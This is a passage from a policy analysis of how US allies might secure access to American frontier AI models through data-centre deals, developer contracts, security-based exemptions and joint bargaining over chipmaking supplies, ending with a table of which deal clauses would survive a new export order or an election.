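The timelines leave out early land permits and the further year a site needs to reach full power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in the figures outside the United States. Even so, Britain, South Korea and Germany clearly miss Leicht's benchmark, which is for a gigawatt, ten times the size of the modelled site. Brookings reports that the EU's own gigafactories should start operating only around mid-2028.

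An ally that matched American speed would only make its site as attractive as one in Texas. To get a promise in return, it would have to be faster or offer something else, such as protection from American politics. Leicht thinks developers would like to spread their political risk but can't wait four years for a site. He also works at Carnegie and commented on the paper, so the model isn't independent support for his plan.

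### Paying for local consent

Opposition within the United States to new data centres helps allies. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block them, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. In the Carnegie model, an extra year of delay would move the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

Voters in allied countries have many of the same worries, especially about electricity prices. Leicht is relaxed about this and told 80,000 Hours that a data centre is "just like a box with a computer in it", which Amazon would pay for. That is a good answer to worries about taxes, but it doesn't address electricity prices, and a data centre needs as much electricity as a city. A government that skips local hearings to save a year may also face court challenges that delay the project by as long.

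Developers can afford to pay for consent. Delay costs $550 million a year per 100 megawatts, or about $46 million a month, so a $100 million fund for towns near a 100-megawatt site would pay for itself if it saved a little over two months. The British government is considering a "covenant" that would make data centres invest in local communities, according to *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* (Collins, 2026). *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay rent to the investors Macquarie and GIC for its new American sites and cover the local electricity bill.

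Phillips-Robins and colleagues want governments to approve projects faster when they meet published conditions, such as paying for grid improvements or using less power when the grid is under strain. They cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the American and European grids could support about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if the sites reduced their demand 1% of the time. They advise against subsidies, since a site worth $10 billion doesn't need them. Politicians would presumably also find it easier to defend a data centre that costs taxpayers nothing.

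These measures help with bills and blackouts. They won't win over someone who thinks the electricity should go to a domestic AI company.

### Contracts with companies

Leicht would rather have allies seek access parity from developers than from the US government. The government can tie a technology deal to its other demands, as it did when it brought food standards into talks with Britain. It also treats access for foreign governments as a national security question, whereas a developer that needs compute is likely to treat it as a commercial deal.

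Leicht's main argument for a contract is that it gives the developer a motive to lobby. If Anthropic has promised access to a country that hosts its data centre, it will want that country exempted from any new export limit. Nvidia and other investors in the site might lobby too. Leicht thinks this would give the ally a much stronger advocate in Washington.

Contracts need fewer votes than treaties, because a company can sign one by itself. The ally's voters get a say only when the contract needs public money, a new law or a building permit.

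Choosing a developer for the deal is awkward. Leicht points out in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that a developer close to the US government gets its diplomatic support and is less likely to face export limits. But foreign buyers may then doubt that the deal makes them more sovereign. A developer that has quarrelled with the White House may seem more trustworthy to voters in Paris, but will probably lobby less effectively.

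Companies change their minds too, as OpenAI did when it pulled back from its British data-centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Britain has memorandums with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but according to Merchant they don't set terms for ordinary British customers.

A US government order can override even a well-written contract, as the June suspension showed. A request may be enough, as Britain discovered in September when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay British tests of their new models. The companies' agreements with Britain did not prevent the interruption. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country's testers would keep their early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

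Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, recalled a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials linked to China. If that is right, a developer's promise to an ally could provoke an export order.

### Restricted models in return for security

Access parity covers only what Americans can buy freely, so it wouldn't give a German power company access to the restricted Mythos models. The Stanford and Carnegie memo suggests that the United States could assure allies of access to its most capable models in return for safety and security commitments. A country might use open models for most work and need the most capable ones for only a few demanding tasks.

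Leicht expects Washington to write the security standard. A South Korean bank that wanted a restricted model would have to show that it had a well-defended network, good general security and no worrying ties to China. Governments and agencies would face a similar test.

Merchant prefers an exemption for a whole country. Under AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, which let the two countries trade defence goods without licences. She wants Australia to get the same exemption for frontier models, in an agreement that doesn't depend on other trade talks.

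*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposed a stricter version for chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. A minister could at least tell voters that the country had passed a published test rather than asked for a favour. But the agency would gain a lot of power over national rules.

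The Stanford and Carnegie memo lists two problems with assured access besides the gap in risk perception. Many governments don't trust American assurances. The bargain suits countries with something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, but offers little to the rest.

One advantage of the bargain over compute for access is that much of what the ally contributes stays useful if the access ends. A bank that has improved its defences is harder to attack whichever model it runs. But a company that drops Chinese suppliers may pay more for years and get nothing back if Washington later withdraws the model.

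### Bargaining together over chipmaking

Allies could also threaten to withhold Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chipmaking equipment and Korean memory unless Washington guaranteed them access to AI models. The Stanford and Carnegie experts warned that such leverage may work only once.

Suppose a year without allied equipment would cost American industry $20 billion, and developing substitutes would cost $30 billion. If companies think there is a 2% chance of a cut-off each year, their expected loss is $400 million a year, so the substitutes aren't worth the money. After a real cut-off, they might raise that estimate to 50%. The expected loss would then be $10 billion a year, and the substitutes would pay for themselves in three years.

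A credible threat to cut off supply could push the threatened country to develop a substitute, just as an actual cut-off could. Allies therefore keep this leverage longest if they rarely mention it, which limits what they can get with it. This matters less for the most advanced lithography machines, because a substitute may take so long to develop that the threat would work several times.

Brookings opposes using these positions to apply pressure, since that would invite a confrontation with Washington. Merchant thinks threats make no sense for a close ally such as Australia, whose supplies are valuable because Washington trusts it. She recommends "cooperative leverage", becoming so useful that cutting Australia off would harm the United States. The asset that provides this leverage has to be essential, hard to replace and scarce. China makes 98% of the world's gallium, for example, and Merchant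 thinks a second Australian refinery could make Australia important enough among the other suppliers. But this works only if American officials think about the ally before they act, and the June order suggests they don't always do so.

Washington can also use separate offers to break up a bargaining coalition, just as it could break up a joint AI project. Suppose the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would each gain 10 from a joint deal, and the United States would give up 30. Washington offers South Korea 12 to settle alone. The other two have a weaker threat without South Korea's memory chips, so they accept 4 each. The United States has given up 20 instead of 30. All three countries can predict this, so each has a reason to settle first.

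Brookings proposes to hold a coalition together by having its members buy from one another. Governments would commit part of their public purchasing to members' companies, and a country that stopped contributing would lose those sales. If leaving cost South Korea 5 in lost contracts, Washington would have to offer it more than 15 to leave, for a total bill of about 23. That is still below 30, so splitting the group would remain worthwhile unless the lost contracts were worth at least 12. The EU's public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, so penalties that large may be possible, although world trade rules limit how far governments can discriminate between suppliers.

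The Brookings plan would require a supermajority for big spending decisions, so no single country could delay the others. Members could run their own AI projects and work with American or Chinese companies, provided they didn't divert shared assets or weaken the group's security. This freedom should make it easier for a government with a national champion to join.

Washington may object anyway. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the American statement on pro-growth AI policies. The draft said that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a coalition of allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

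### Which clauses survive

| Clause | After a second export order | After opponents win an election |
|---|---|---|
| The developer promises access parity | Fails, because the law overrides it | Survives if the new government keeps its side |
| The host may stop the data centre | Survives, but can't restore the model | Survives, and opponents may want to use it |
| The host may run other models on reserved chips | Survives, with a weaker model | Survives |
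| Washington exempts the ally or approved users | Survives until Washington changes it | Survives while the ally meets the conditions |
| Members withhold supplies together | Works too slowly | Fails if an important member leaves |
| Members pay into a fund in advance | Survives, and can pay for a fallback | Survives for money already paid |
| Developers get an exemption from copyright law | Makes no difference | Fails if parliament repeals it |
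| The ally keeps named areas of regulation | Makes no difference | Survives, and gives opponents less to attack |

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the June suspension was a "red herring" in the debate over access parity, since Americans lost the models too. Merchant thinks it proves that Washington will discriminate by nationality. Merchant has the better argument about the next order, because a developer that has prepared may be able to block foreigners and keep serving Americans.

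Leicht replies that parity is insurance against economic favouritism, because if a model were truly dangerous, Washington wouldn't let ordinary Americans have it either. That may be true of models on general sale, but Axios reported in July that the administration was keeping allies away from the most powerful models, which parity doesn't cover.

A developer might also lobby less hard against a second order. Anthropic needed 18 days to get the June controls lifted, even with every customer cut off from its two best models. If it could keep its American customers next time, it would have less to lose by waiting. The host could stop the developer's data centre in response, but this would punish a company for obeying its own government. Hospitals still using the older models there might lose those as well.

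Withholding chipmaking equipment would take far too long to have an effect. An export order can cut off access to a model within hours, but withholding a machine may not reduce the supply of chips for many months. By then the ally would have settled or found another model.

Clauses that don't need anyone in America to act are more useful. An ally that avoids tying its data centres to one developer, as Leicht recommends, could reserve some of the chips for its own operator, with the right to run an open model on them as soon as access stops. Chatham House recommends reserving funding, agreeing on alternative suppliers in advance, and setting written conditions for any suspension. Money is easier to secure than a promise of continued service, because the developer can pay it into a fund before anything goes wrong. Even with these protections, a hospital that lost access would have a weaker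 model than before.

An election in the allied country is most dangerous to the deal before the data centre opens, because opponents can cancel a building site fairly easily but will find it harder to close a working data centre once local firms depend on the models that came with it. If a parliament sits for a fixed four years and the government signs the deal at a random point in its term, a site that takes 24 months, as in the United States, has a 50% chance of facing an election before the first chips run. For a site that takes 42 months, as in Germany, the chance is about 88%.

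Some of what developers want would make the deal more vulnerable. Leicht's offer to them includes exemptions from copyright and data protection rules, so that they can train models in the ally's territory as freely as in America. The exemptions would turn authors and publishers against the deal, and a new parliament could repeal them. If the promise of access depended on the exemptions, it would lapse too. If the deal left those rules alone, the next government could change them without breaking the agreement. The text that reassured Wallonia similarly confirmed governments' right to regulate.

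Leicht proposes irrevocable advance payments for his joint frontier project. These bind a new government more firmly, which protects the project if one country changes government, but voters who have just elected a party to stop the spending may feel that their vote changed nothing. Such payments suit a fallback fund, which most parties can support, better than a contested data centre.

A clear exit clause may protect the rest of the deal, because opponents who can promise to leave lawfully have less reason to promise to break the whole agreement. If the ally had to give 24 months' notice, the developer could build a replacement in the United States before it lost the site. The developer can't promise the ally the same notice, because a new order from Washington might again give it 90 minutes.
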